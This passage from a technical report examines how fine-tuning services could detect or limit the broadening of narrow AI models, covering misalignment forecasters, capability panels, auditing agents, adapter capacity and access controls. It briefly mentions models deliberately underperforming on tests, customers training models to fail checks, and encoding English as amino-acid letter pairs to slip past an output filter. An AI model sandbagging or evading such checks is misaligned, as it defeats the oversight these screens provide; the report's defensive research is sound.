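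Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the prediction between an AI auditor and a simple statistical formula. The auditor read samples from the dataset and rated how coherently and how broadly the dataset pushed toward misbehavior. The formula combined these ratings with how common the misbehavior usually was and how often the model already showed it. This forecaster reached 0.80 on datasets and models not used to fit the formula.

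Adding the forecaster's ratings to an ordinary content classifier also helped it find bad examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. Removing flagged examples from a real chat dataset usually improved the trained models' scores on multiple-choice tests of alignment, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

In this study, the choice of dataset affected the outcome more than the choice of model did. This is weak evidence for screening the file alone, because all the models were general language models, which differ from each other much less than a protein model differs from a chatbot.

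Predicting whether data will cause misbehavior is very different from detecting whether it will broaden a narrow model. As controls, the study's researchers fine-tuned models on data that should not cause misalignment: accurate questions and answers about astronomy, geography, law, music theory, education and health. A perfect forecaster of misbehavior would give these files low scores, but a screen for broadening would need to catch data like this if it were used to fine-tune a protein model.

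### Has anyone forecast capability?

Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, forecast a capability score instead of a character trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, in more than 1,300 separate runs and tested each finished model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They then trained a predictor on 24 features of each run. Fourteen described the data, including its size, diversity, share of near-duplicates and perplexity. The other ten came from a trial of 100 training steps and included how fast and how steadily the loss fell.

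| Forecast based on | Typical error (percentage points) | Forecasts within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 6.58 | 32.8% |
| Data features | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Trial-run features | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Both sets of features | 1.47 | 95.1% |

Perplexity is another way of expressing the model's loss, so the first row supports the earlier doubts about using loss alone. The full method is accurate enough to suggest that a short trial could help a screen, and each trial takes only about eight minutes.

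The predictor is of limited use here, partly because it forecasts one overall exam score, which could hide a new skill in a single subject. Qwen2.5-7B usually scores above 70% on MMLU, but only about 3% of the fine-tuned models did, so most runs apparently damaged the model. The predictor therefore learned mainly to estimate how much ability a broad model would lose. Luo and colleagues warn against treating it as a safety filter.

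The predictor also needs many past runs on the same model. The team trained separate predictors for two other language models, using 400 and 450 runs, with typical errors of 5.0 and 3.8 points respectively. To train a similar predictor, a company hosting a protein model would need to fine-tune it hundreds of times on varied data, including data that did broaden it. That would be expensive, but a company with only one model to protect might consider it worthwhile.

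Longer trials would help less and less. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the expected squared error of the best possible forecast into two parts:

error(c) = E + V(c), where V(c) shrinks no faster than K × c^(−α)

Here c is the computing spent on the trial, and K and α are constants that depend on the task. E is the error that would remain after observing the whole training run, and V(c) is the error from observing only part of it. If α were 0.5, halving V would take four times as much computing. In the *TuneAhead* experiment, doubling the trial to 200 steps raised the share of forecasts within two points from 82.5% to only 82.8%.

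This limit assumes training has settled into a stable phase near a good solution, and the theory doesn't cover abrupt early changes. A protein model learning English starts far from a good solution, so a short trial might reveal even less than the formula suggests.

### What would the amount of training show?

Volume is the easiest signal to measure. The service knows how many tokens a file contains and how many times it will train on them. For a transformer, the standard estimate of the computing required is:

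C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats, and the result is in arithmetic operations. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 100,000 tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, and training it on 100 billion tokens takes a million times as many. LoRA reduces the computation by roughly a third because it leaves most of the weights unchanged.

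A volume limit, like a cap on file size, could stop attempts to teach a model a distant subject but not small additions to a related one. It would also have to apply to the combined data from successive jobs on the same model.

A limit on total volume would apply regardless of subject, so it would also stop a biotechnology company with a billion tokens of protein sequences. Counting only the tokens outside the declared domain would be fairer, but the count would include the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly labels 5% of legitimate tokens as outside the domain, a legitimate protein file of 100 million tokens appears to contain 5 million of them. A limit of 2 million, about the amount that restored medical prose in the suppressed billion-weight model, would reject that file. No one seems to have tested a volume limit against actual gains in breadth.

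### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate screen can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a service that hosts many models receives 10,000 uploads, of which 20 would broaden a narrow model. A screen that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,980 would produce 18 correct alarms and 499 false ones.

True alarms: 0.90 × 20 = 18

False alarms: 0.05 × 9,980 = 499

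Share of alarms that are right: 18 / (18 + 499) ≈ 3.5%

Staff would have to investigate about 29 uploads for each real case they found, and they would still miss two real cases. For half of the alarms to be right, the screen could wrongly flag at most about 0.18% of ordinary uploads.

The *TuneAhead* results show the same effect with real forecasts. Luo and colleagues used their predictor to select runs expected to score above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 50%, about 44% of all runs actually qualified, and their figures imply that 97% of the selected runs were correct choices. With the same predictor and a threshold of 70%, only about 3% of all runs qualified, and the share of correct choices fell to about 28%.

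The misalignment forecaster would do worse in this setting. Chen and colleagues report about 70% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. If a screen for broadening caught 70% of real cases and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, it would produce 14 true alarms and 2,994 false ones from the same 10,000 uploads.

A second screen would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, it would reduce the 517 flagged uploads to about 16 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 39% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice the mistakes would overlap. For example, English notes about proteins could trigger both a domain classifier and a loss test.

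### Better odds with one specialist model

A company that hosts only a protein model should have fewer false alarms. Most of its customers would upload protein data, so material from another field would stand out. The company could also tune its thresholds to one model and one training method. Suppose this lowers the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, with everything else unchanged.

| Service | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
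|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, 5% wrongly flagged | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| One protein model, 0.5% wrongly flagged | 18 | 50 | 26% |

A smaller specialist company with 1,000 uploads and two real cases would have the same odds but only about seven alarms. An employee could check each file and call the customer.

A company that hosts general models doesn't have this advantage. Its customers legitimately upload contracts, medical notes, French lessons and computer code, so normal uploads don't all belong to one field. Its models also already cover nearly every subject to some degree. If none of them is narrow, there is no narrow model for an upload to broaden, so every alarm is false, however accurate the screen is.

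The specialist's advantage depends on how many of its customers have good reasons to upload unusual data. Some would upload plain-language instructions paired with protein sequences so that they could type requests such as "make this enzyme stable at 60°C". Others might include laboratory protocols or research papers. If 10% of the legitimate uploads contained enough English to be flagged, the 10,000 uploads would produce about 1,043 false alarms, and only 1.7% of all alarms would be correct, a lower share than for the service with many models.

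The company could add English text about proteins to the declared domain, which would stop most of these alarms. But a protein model fine-tuned on enough of that text could learn to follow English instructions, a skill that is useful outside its original domain. The company therefore has to decide whether it is willing to let the model learn English before it can count false alarms.

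## Can capability tests after fine-tuning fill the gap?

Tests after fine-tuning can catch large gains in the subjects they cover. They can miss small gains, subjects nobody thought to test, and abilities the model has but doesn't show. Unlike a screen, they measure the change in the model's abilities directly. A service gives the model the same exam before and after training, so it doesn't need a theory of which data cause broadening. If a protein model learns geography, its geography score should rise whether the knowledge came from textbooks, stray text in a protein file, or ten small fine-tuning jobs in a row.

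Providers already test finished models for harmful answers, so they could test for breadth by adding new questions to that stage. They must train a model before they can test it, but this does little damage if they don't release the model until they have the results.

### A panel and a limit

The basic tool is a capability panel, a fixed set of tests across many domains that the service runs before and after fine-tuning. For a protein model, the procedure could work like this:

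1. Run the panel on the original model.
2. Run it on every checkpoint the customer could deploy, and on the finished model.
3. For each domain outside the declared one, subtract the original model's score from the new score.
4. Release the model only if every gain is below a set limit.

The limit has to apply to each domain separately. If a model gains 30 points in contract law and nothing in 39 other domains, its average rises by only 0.75 points. *TIDE* (2026), which breaks benchmark scores down by capability, reports that an update within one model family improved some capabilities and degraded others, which a single score would not show.

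Testing only an early checkpoint isn't safe, because some abilities appear suddenly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the same training may or may not produce an ability, depending on the random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes sudden jumps in ability within single training runs of small language models. Both papers studied training from scratch, but a protein model learning English might behave similarly. If so, it could fail a test halfway through training and still be able to do the task at the end. A second run on the same data could also turn out differently, so the service has to test the exact weights it plans to release.

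### Why compare with the original model?

The last approved version is the wrong baseline because customers can fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Suppose the limit on gains is 10 points and a customer runs six jobs in a row, each adding 8 points in contract law. Every job passes if the service compares the result with the previous version, yet the six jobs raise the model's score from 30% to 78%. If the service compared each result with the original model, it would stop the customer at the second job, when the total gain reached 16 points.

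The service should also rerun the original model each time instead of relying on stored scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test that compares models' behavior before and after fine-tuning, such as whether they refuse harmful requests. On that test, scores for the same unmodified model varied by up to about three points from one server to another.

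Kaplan mostly used a different baseline, a copy of the model fine-tuned on correct medical advice, to find out what harmful advice added to the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. A protein company could likewise fine-tune a copy on ordinary protein data. Comparing its model with that copy would help explain a gain in capability, but a customer can use a new capability whatever caused it, so the release limit should still be based on a comparison with the original model.

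### What 200 questions can detect

Suppose the panel has 40 domains with 200 questions each, and the original model gets 30% right in every domain. If the service uses different questions for the second test, the standard error of the gain, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is:

SE = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 4.6 points

For one domain, the service could flag any gain above 1.64 standard errors, which chance alone would produce 5% of the time. With 40 independent domains, that rule would wrongly flag at least one of them in 87% of harmless jobs (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The usual correction divides the 5% by 40, which raises the threshold to 3.02 standard errors:

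3.02 × 4.6 ≈ 14 points

The panel would therefore miss most gains below about 14 points. It would catch a true gain of 10 points about one time in five, and a gain of about 18 points 80% of the time. Skipping the correction causes problems in other model comparisons too. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, reanalyzed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after a similar correction.

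Asking both models the same questions helps, because some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for this paired design:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two models' scores, and r is the correlation between their results on individual questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than 100,000 pairs of models and gives a rule of thumb that corresponds to an r of about 0.5. Averaging each model's results over many answers to every question reduces the paired standard error further. In Wang's example with 164 programming problems, it falls from about 4 points with one answer per problem to between 1 and 2 points.

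| Design, with 40 domains | Standard error | Flagging threshold | Gain caught 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions before and after | 4.6 points | 14 points | 18 points |
| Same questions, r = 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Same questions, averaged answers | 1 to 2 | 3 to 6 | 4 to 8 |

The last row assumes that the panel's questions behave like those programming problems.

Pairing may help less with a narrow model because the model is mostly guessing. On questions with four options, a model that knew 7% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 30%. Its lucky guesses would fall on different questions each time, so r would be only about 0.17 and the threshold nearly 13 points. Averaging ten answers per question shrinks the noise from guessing to about 1.3 points and the threshold to about 4, or somewhat more if training changes which answers the model knows. Miller recommends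 using the probability the model gives to the right option where possible, which removes the randomness of sampled answers.

These figures are calculated as if the questions were independent. Many exams include several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error.

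Testing in two stages would also help. The service could first flag every domain with a gain above 7.5 points, then retest the flagged domains with 1,000 new questions each. In the retest, a gain would need to exceed only about 4 points, which is close to the sensitivity of the paired design. The first stage would wrongly flag about two of the 40 domains, so a harmless job would need only about 2,000 more questions per model.

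### Held-out loss or exam questions?

Held-out loss is a more precise measure than accuracy because every token contributes to it. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) divided the spread of scores between models by the random variation in one model's score near the end of training. Replacing accuracy with a loss measure raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on school mathematics problems and from 2.0 to 41.8 on a programming test.

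A panel based on loss could be very sensitive. Suppose it has 200 passages per domain, and the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across passages. The standard error is then 0.007, and the threshold for 40 domains is about 0.02. Glarou and Jaggi's page filter raised their largest model's loss on medical articles by 0.21, about ten times that threshold.

A suitable panel already exists for English text and code. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) covers 546 domains, including academic fields, internet forums and programming languages, with a target of about 100,000 tokens in each. Magnusson and colleagues warn that a model that fits a domain's text better isn't necessarily better at the skills that matter there. Formatting can also affect perplexity more than anything else does. The same model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171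 on another that overlapped with it.

Loss can suggest a capability gain that tests don't confirm, or miss one that they detect. With Glarou and Jaggi's page-filtered models, a loss panel would have shown a gain in medicine that scores on medical questions didn't confirm. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues gave small language models a short warm-up on an artificial puzzle before ordinary training. The models later did up to 3.9 points better on questions that require several steps of reasoning, with almost no change in perplexity. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) reports that further training changed perplexity substantially in some models while their scores on trivia questions stayed similar.

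Exam questions can miss what a narrow model knows. A protein model that has just read a geography textbook may know some geography without understanding what a multiple-choice question is. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) describes a program that takes sentences from a field's own papers, cuts each one off just before a technical term, and records how highly the model ranks the right word. This test doesn't require the model to understand instructions, and it ignores the common words that dominate ordinary loss. Its results had a 0.99 correlation with those of a test based on an expert's textbook.

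The measures work best together. A service could use loss to find domains where the model may have changed, then use sentence completions and exam questions to test whether it has learned anything useful.

### Subjects missing from the panel

A panel of 40 domains does not measure capability in a 41st. Adding domains reduces sensitivity only slightly. With 546 domains instead of 40, the correction for multiple comparisons raises the threshold in the first row of the table from about 14 points to about 17. Writing questions for the added domains is the harder part. The program by Sharma and colleagues could help, because it builds a test from any collection of papers without human annotators, but somebody still has to think of the field and find text about it.

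Another option is to compare models' answers without deciding beforehand which differences to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations and had an AI model describe how the answers differed. In one pair, this revealed that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made a model give harmful advice, even though such advice appeared in only 3.4% of its answers to a separate set of prompts. In another pair, it did not reveal that a model had been trained to assume the user was female. The model never stated this assumption in its answers, and few of the prompts could have drawn it out. New knowledge of contract law could go unnoticed in the same way if nobody in the 1,000 conversations asked about contracts.

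A service that holds the weights can also compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes feeding unrelated web text to both versions and subtracting one set of activations from the other. An AI agent that saw the differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models. In *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026), a similar comparison identified which of three domains a model had been tuned on, and it was right in all 12 cases.

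The trace seems to come from a theme that all the training examples share, and mixing in unrelated data mostly removed it. The method should therefore work better on a file about contract law alone than on one covering ten school subjects, unlike topic entropy, which should work better on the broader file.

### Abilities that a test does not draw out

Prompt-based tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) points out. Prompt format alone can shift a score. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models appeared to lose 3.1 points when they and the originals all used one fixed format, but 1.6 points when each model used its best format. The fixed format exaggerated the loss, and in a test for breadth the same mistake would hide part of a gain. The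 service should try several formats, choose each model's best one on one set of questions, and measure the gain on another.

Some models can reason in writing before they answer, and whether this reasoning is turned on can matter even more. Kaplan fine-tuned one such model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. The same fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. This was a change in behavior, not in knowledge, but a panel run in only one setting could miss a change in the other.

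A model might also deliberately underperform or exploit its knowledge that it is being tested, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well leading models recognize tests. This is unlikely in a protein model that has only just learned to read. A more realistic concern is that a customer who knows about the panel could train the model to fail it. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests showed no less change than the others.

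A little further training can reveal a hidden ability, as it did with the password-locked models. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), supervised fine-tuning is the most widely used method for this. But the tester must determine whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) deal with this by making learning difficult. They train only a small random share of the adjustable weights, usually for 100 steps, on examples of a suspected behavior. A model that already has the behavior starts showing it, while a model that would have to learn it from scratch mostly doesn't. In one test, they trained 5% of these weights in a Qwen model. An earlier search had found that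 this model sometimes pretends to have run code, but had found no prompts that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With the limited training, the model reached 64% of its full-training score on pretending to run code and 0% on the other two behaviors.

A fine-tuning service could give the original and the fine-tuned model the same short course in contract law and compare how fast they learn. If the fine-tuned model learned much faster at the start, that would suggest it already knew some law. The method usually needs a similar model without the behavior, and the original can serve as one. However, Kane and colleagues used it to look for behaviors the models were already capable of, not for new knowledge. The method also depends on training the right share of the weights, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

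### How stable are the measurements?

Most of the evidence on reliability comes from safety tests, and it is not encouraging. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes fine-tuning a small Llama model several times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82. If a limit lay between those scores, the customer could fail, resubmit the same file and pass.

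Kaplan found better agreement between repeated fine-tunes, but the test used only 35 harmful requests and could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the AI model that scored the answers, so adding questions would help more than finding a better scorer.

A judge can still make consistent errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them after each pass through the data. Some models trained on multiple-choice science questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous advice. The automatic judge rated many of these letters unsafe, although they gave no useful help. The results also depended on the benchmark, the judge and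 the checkpoint, since harmfulness often rose in the first two passes and later fell.

A test panel with fixed answers doesn't need a judge, but the format of the questions can still affect the scores. A model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions about proteins may do better on a multiple-choice law exam just because it has learned to reply with a letter. The service could test for this by asking for the same facts in a different format.

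### What would it cost, and how much breadth is too much?

Testing takes much less computing than a large training job but can take more than a small one. If each of the 8,000 questions takes 300 tokens, running the panel once on both models processes 4.8 million tokens. Processing a token in a test takes about a third of the computing that training on it does, so the panel takes as much computing as training on 1.6 million tokens. That is about 1.3% of one pass over a full 512 MB Azure file, but 16 times as much as one pass over the 100,000 tokens that taught a filtered model to predict medical prose. Generating ten answers per question would multiply the computing by up to ten.

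Short fine-tuning runs to draw out hidden abilities take more compute. Training both models on 800 examples of 300 tokens for each of 40 domains would use about 19 million tokens, or 15% of a pass over a full file. A service would probably reserve these runs for domains where the panel or the file gave reason for suspicion.

There is no agreed limit on how large a gain is acceptable. Kaplan used five points as a reference for "no effect" in tests of behavior, but did not set that number before taking the measurements. A limit is meaningless if it is below the smallest gain the panel can detect, so a five-point limit won't work for the simplest design above. Even a detectable gain may be too small to matter. A rise from 30% to 45% on a four-option law exam is clear evidence of learning, but the model would still be too inaccurate to use for legal advice.

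A limit on the final score may fit broadening better, since broadening means reaching useful competence. The company could, for example, set the limit at the score of an adult with no training in the field. It would still have to decide which fields matter. A company that relies on its protein model being unable to follow English instructions should set a strict limit for English but could set a looser one for geography.

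### AI auditors that inspect the file and both models

Egler, Schulman and Carlini tested a more flexible approach in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (October 2025). They gave an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, access to the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model. The auditor could read examples, get a summary of the whole file, question both models, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and write short programs. It then rated the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

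The test set had eight models fine-tuned to be harmful, using data that passed basic content moderation, and five fine-tuned on harmless data. Each model went through 20 audits with each set of tools. The table shows the share of harmful-model audits that raised an alarm, at two false-alarm rates.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
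| Harm benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| File, questions and a benchmark adapted to the file | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Questioning the models was almost useless on its own, because the auditor didn't know what to ask. It worked much better when the auditor could also use the file to decide what to ask. This could help with subjects missing from a panel. For example, an auditor that found contract law in a protein company's file could question both models about it.

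The false-alarm rate is uncertain because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models. A 1% rate therefore means one false alarm, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Adding tools sometimes made the auditor too suspicious, which is why the full set did so badly when no false alarms were allowed. The auditor gave high risk scores to a harmless dataset about proteins and their role in disease, the kind of data a protein company would see every day, because it mistook the data for false medical information.

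A second-level auditor that reviewed ten audits of the same job caught 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for single audits. All of these audits used only the file and questions to both models. Each single audit cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120.

Here too, most alarms would be false if real cases were rare. With 20 real cases among 10,000 uploads, the full set of tools would give about 11 true alarms and 100 false ones.

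### What would an auditor need to look for breadth?

The auditor's instructions would need to change first. Egler and colleagues told the auditor to judge the fine-tuned model by AI companies' safety policies, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. A protein model that had learned French would count as safe by that standard. To detect this kind of broadening, the auditor would need to know the model's declared domain and test whether the fine-tuned model can do anything useful outside it that the original could not.

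The auditor would also need different tools. A bank of questions and answers from many subjects would replace the harm benchmark, and the auditor should be able to give both models a short course in a subject. If the model accepts only protein or DNA sequences, the auditor would have to put the questions in that form. The comparison model would have to be the true original. Egler and colleagues assume that the model is harmless before the fine-tuning job begins. The equivalent assumption here, that the model starts out narrow, fails if the customer starts from a model that earlier jobs have already broadened.

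Finally, researchers would need new test cases. One of the study's harmless jobs taught GPT models Kashmiri, a language with little training data. A high risk score for that job was a false alarm, but an auditor checking for breadth should flag the same job on a protein model. To measure detection and false-alarm rates, researchers would have to fine-tune narrow models on many files, use long exams to confirm which models had broadened, and include many ordinary protein jobs that did not broaden the model. No published study seems to have done this.

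## What else can a fine-tuning service restrict?

A service can also limit broadening without judging the data, by restricting who can train the model, how much a fine-tuning job can change it, or what people may use it for. Almost all of these controls work only if the service keeps the weights.

### Keeping the weights on the host's servers

While the weights stay on the host's machines, customers can only send data and prompts and receive answers. The host can refuse a job, read a request or withdraw a model. But anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model further on rented hardware, with no token limit and no one checking the purpose, and the host can't take the copy back. The training can also be cheap, as it was for Maiwald and colleagues' virus-filtered protein models.

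A host could let customers take the LoRA adapter, the small set of numbers that fine-tuning adds, while keeping the base model to itself. The adapter does nothing without the base model. This gives no protection if the base model is already public, like the Llama and Qwen models on Azure.

Honest customers lose some privacy and independence. They must upload their data, and the adapter retains part of it. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on records containing planted secret numbers stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. Customers also lose their fine-tuned models when the host retires the base model, as OpenAI's customers will in January 2027.

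A fine-tuning service that keeps the weights can apply other controls, but keeping the weights doesn't prevent broadening by itself. A thief who copied the weights would escape all of these controls.

### Approving customers and purposes

A service can ask customers to prove who they are and state what they want the model for. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes increasingly strict checks for access to data, which a fine-tuning service could adapt. These are managed access, accredited identity, approval of each use, and screening in advance. A protein company might let any verified laboratory train on protein sequences but require approval of the specific use before a customer could add English text.

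An approval process lets the service consider facts that no test of the file or the model can show, such as who the applicant is. The same improvement in a model's English might be welcome at a university but worrying in an anonymous account. The application also gives the service a written statement of the model's intended domain, which it can compare with the uploaded data.

The drawback is delay, which would probably hurt newcomers without an established institution most. The pathogen-data paper reports that US National Institutes of Health committees can take months to screen requests for human genetic data. Scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The paper recommends guaranteed response times and a neutral body to hear appeals.

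An approved customer can still broaden a model by accident, change its plans or have its account stolen. The paper suggests watching for unusual behavior, such as a surge in downloads or access from an unexpected country, which doesn't require reading anyone's data. A fine-tuning service could also watch for sudden changes in upload size. But good records of normal behavior are scarce, so false alarms are likely.

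### How much can a small adapter hold?

Caps on tokens or compute do little to prevent small additions in a related subject. A cap on the number of trainable parameters instead limits how much information fine-tuning can add to the model, however much data is used.

Tan and colleagues measured that limit. They trained adapters to memorize sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so that each sequence x carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Nothing else the model knows can help it predict random tokens, so any improvement must come from memory:

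m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

Here p(x) is the probability the trained model gives to the whole sequence, and m(x) is the number of bits it has memorized. The researchers added sequences until the total stopped rising. These are the results for a model with 2.2 million weights:

| Trained part | Trainable numbers | Bits stored per number |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, inner dimension 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
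| LoRA on all layers, inner dimension 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on MLP layers only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention layers only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.19 |

A host that wanted to limit learning could choose where the adapter goes as well as its size. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters on MLP layers, which process each position in a sequence separately, stored more than four times as much as adapters of the same size on attention layers, which move information between positions. Another option is prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a few artificial inputs placed before the prompt.

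An ordinary adapter still has plenty of room. With an inner dimension of 16, an adapter on all the large matrices of a typical seven-billion-weight model has about 40 million numbers. At two bits each, it can hold about 10 MB:

40,000,000 × 2 = 80,000,000 bits = 10 MB

That is 160 times the 500,000 bits that the hypothetical protein model absorbed from a textbook. Even an inner dimension of 1 would leave room for about ten textbooks. Memorizing random tokens differs from learning a subject, so these figures show only that storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. They may also be too low, because the amount stored was still rising slowly when training stopped.

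Using a base model that knows nothing about the subject doesn't seem to reduce how much an adapter can store either. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a frozen model with random weights. The adapter stored only 0.71 bits per number at first, because the frozen output layer could not produce confident predictions. When they also trained a number that scaled the outputs, storage rose to 3.23 bits per number, slightly more than on a pretrained model.

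*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also reports that an adapter's capacity is finite and grows with its inner dimension. It found that smaller adapters can be more efficient for their size, whereas Tan and colleagues found the reverse. The adapters in the two studies memorized different kinds of material, which may explain the disagreement.

Adapters can also learn real subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained an 800-million-weight model on web text, code and general scientific papers. They froze it and trained a separate adapter for each of four fields, using about 40 million tokens per field: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The adapters brought the loss in each field close to that of a model pretrained on the same data. This is good evidence that LoRA can add a field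 to a model already trained on English. But the adapters were large, at about 6% of the model's size, compared with 0.6% in the seven-billion-weight example, and the researchers warn that longer fine-tuning might exceed what LoRA can learn.

A cap on adapter size must also apply across repeated jobs. If the service merges each adapter into the weights before starting the next job, k adapters of rank r can add up to a change of rank kr. If it keeps training the same adapter instead, the total change stays within rank r. In either case, a cap tight enough to stop the model from learning the contents of ten textbooks could also stop a biotechnology company from teaching it a large new family of proteins.

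### Checking the subject of live requests

The host could let the model broaden but restrict its use to the declared domain. A domain classifier would check every request and answer, and the host would refuse anything outside that domain, such as contract law, even if it were harmless.

For some protein models, the host could restrict the output to the 20 letters that stand for amino acids. A model that had learned English then could not write it directly. A customer who controls the training data could get around this by teaching the model a code that writes each character as a pair of amino-acid letters. There are 400 such pairs, more than enough for every character on a keyboard. The host could look for outputs to which the original model assigns a low probability, but a new protein design might also get a low probability.

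This restriction would stop the model from explaining its designs in words, and many honest customers would want those explanations. A classifier is more flexible but makes mistakes. If it wrongly refused 1% of legitimate requests, a laboratory sending 2,000 a day would have about 20 refused. Customers would also have to let the host read their research questions.

A request can belong to two subjects at once. For example, a classifier might reasonably accept a request for a contract licensing a new enzyme as part of the protein business. A subject check also passes dangerous requests inside the declared domain, such as one for a toxic protein, so the host would still need a harm filter. Roland and colleagues point out that output filters leave the ability in the model, where a determined user may still reach it.

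### Removable parts and resistance to learning

Roland and colleagues propose putting hazardous knowledge in parts of the model that the host can switch off. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each sensitive field beside the main part, or core, of every MLP layer. The layer's output is:

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E_core is the core, Eᵢ is the module for field i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During pretraining, a batch of virology text always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time, so most virology-specific knowledge ends up in the module. A host could switch that module on for an approved vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

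The researchers first tested this on children's stories, choosing four story topics as the knowledge to remove. They scored each model by the fraction of training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss on those topics, so a score of 1 means the model does as well on them as a fully trained ordinary model. They then fine-tuned each model on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

| Method | Score on removed topics | After fine-tuning |
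|---|---|---|
| GRAM, modules off | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering the pretraining data | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after pretraining | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM resisted about as well as filtering the data out, while unlearning almost completely failed. The scores start high because the topics share most of their language with the other stories. In the experiment with virology and the other technical fields, GRAM did better than filtering when only half of the training data had labels. Its score on the removed fields was lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.85, because unlabeled virology text also tended to update the virology module.

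The fine-tuning tests on those technical fields used only about 500,000 tokens per field, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with substantially more tokens. The researchers measured only loss, in models of up to five billion weights, and don't know whether later chat training would weaken the separation. Some knowledge may also be too entangled with useful biology to separate cleanly. Honest users who needed the missing field would have to apply for access.

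GRAM protects only against capabilities in fields that the developer has named and labeled. A protein model that never learned contract law has no contract-law module to switch off, and removing a virology module doesn't stop the model's core from learning French.

Training a model to resist further learning has a similar limit. A developer can simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights to slow the attack's progress, but the simulation needs examples of the subject. The suppression method in *DETER* also starts from a set of medical pages.

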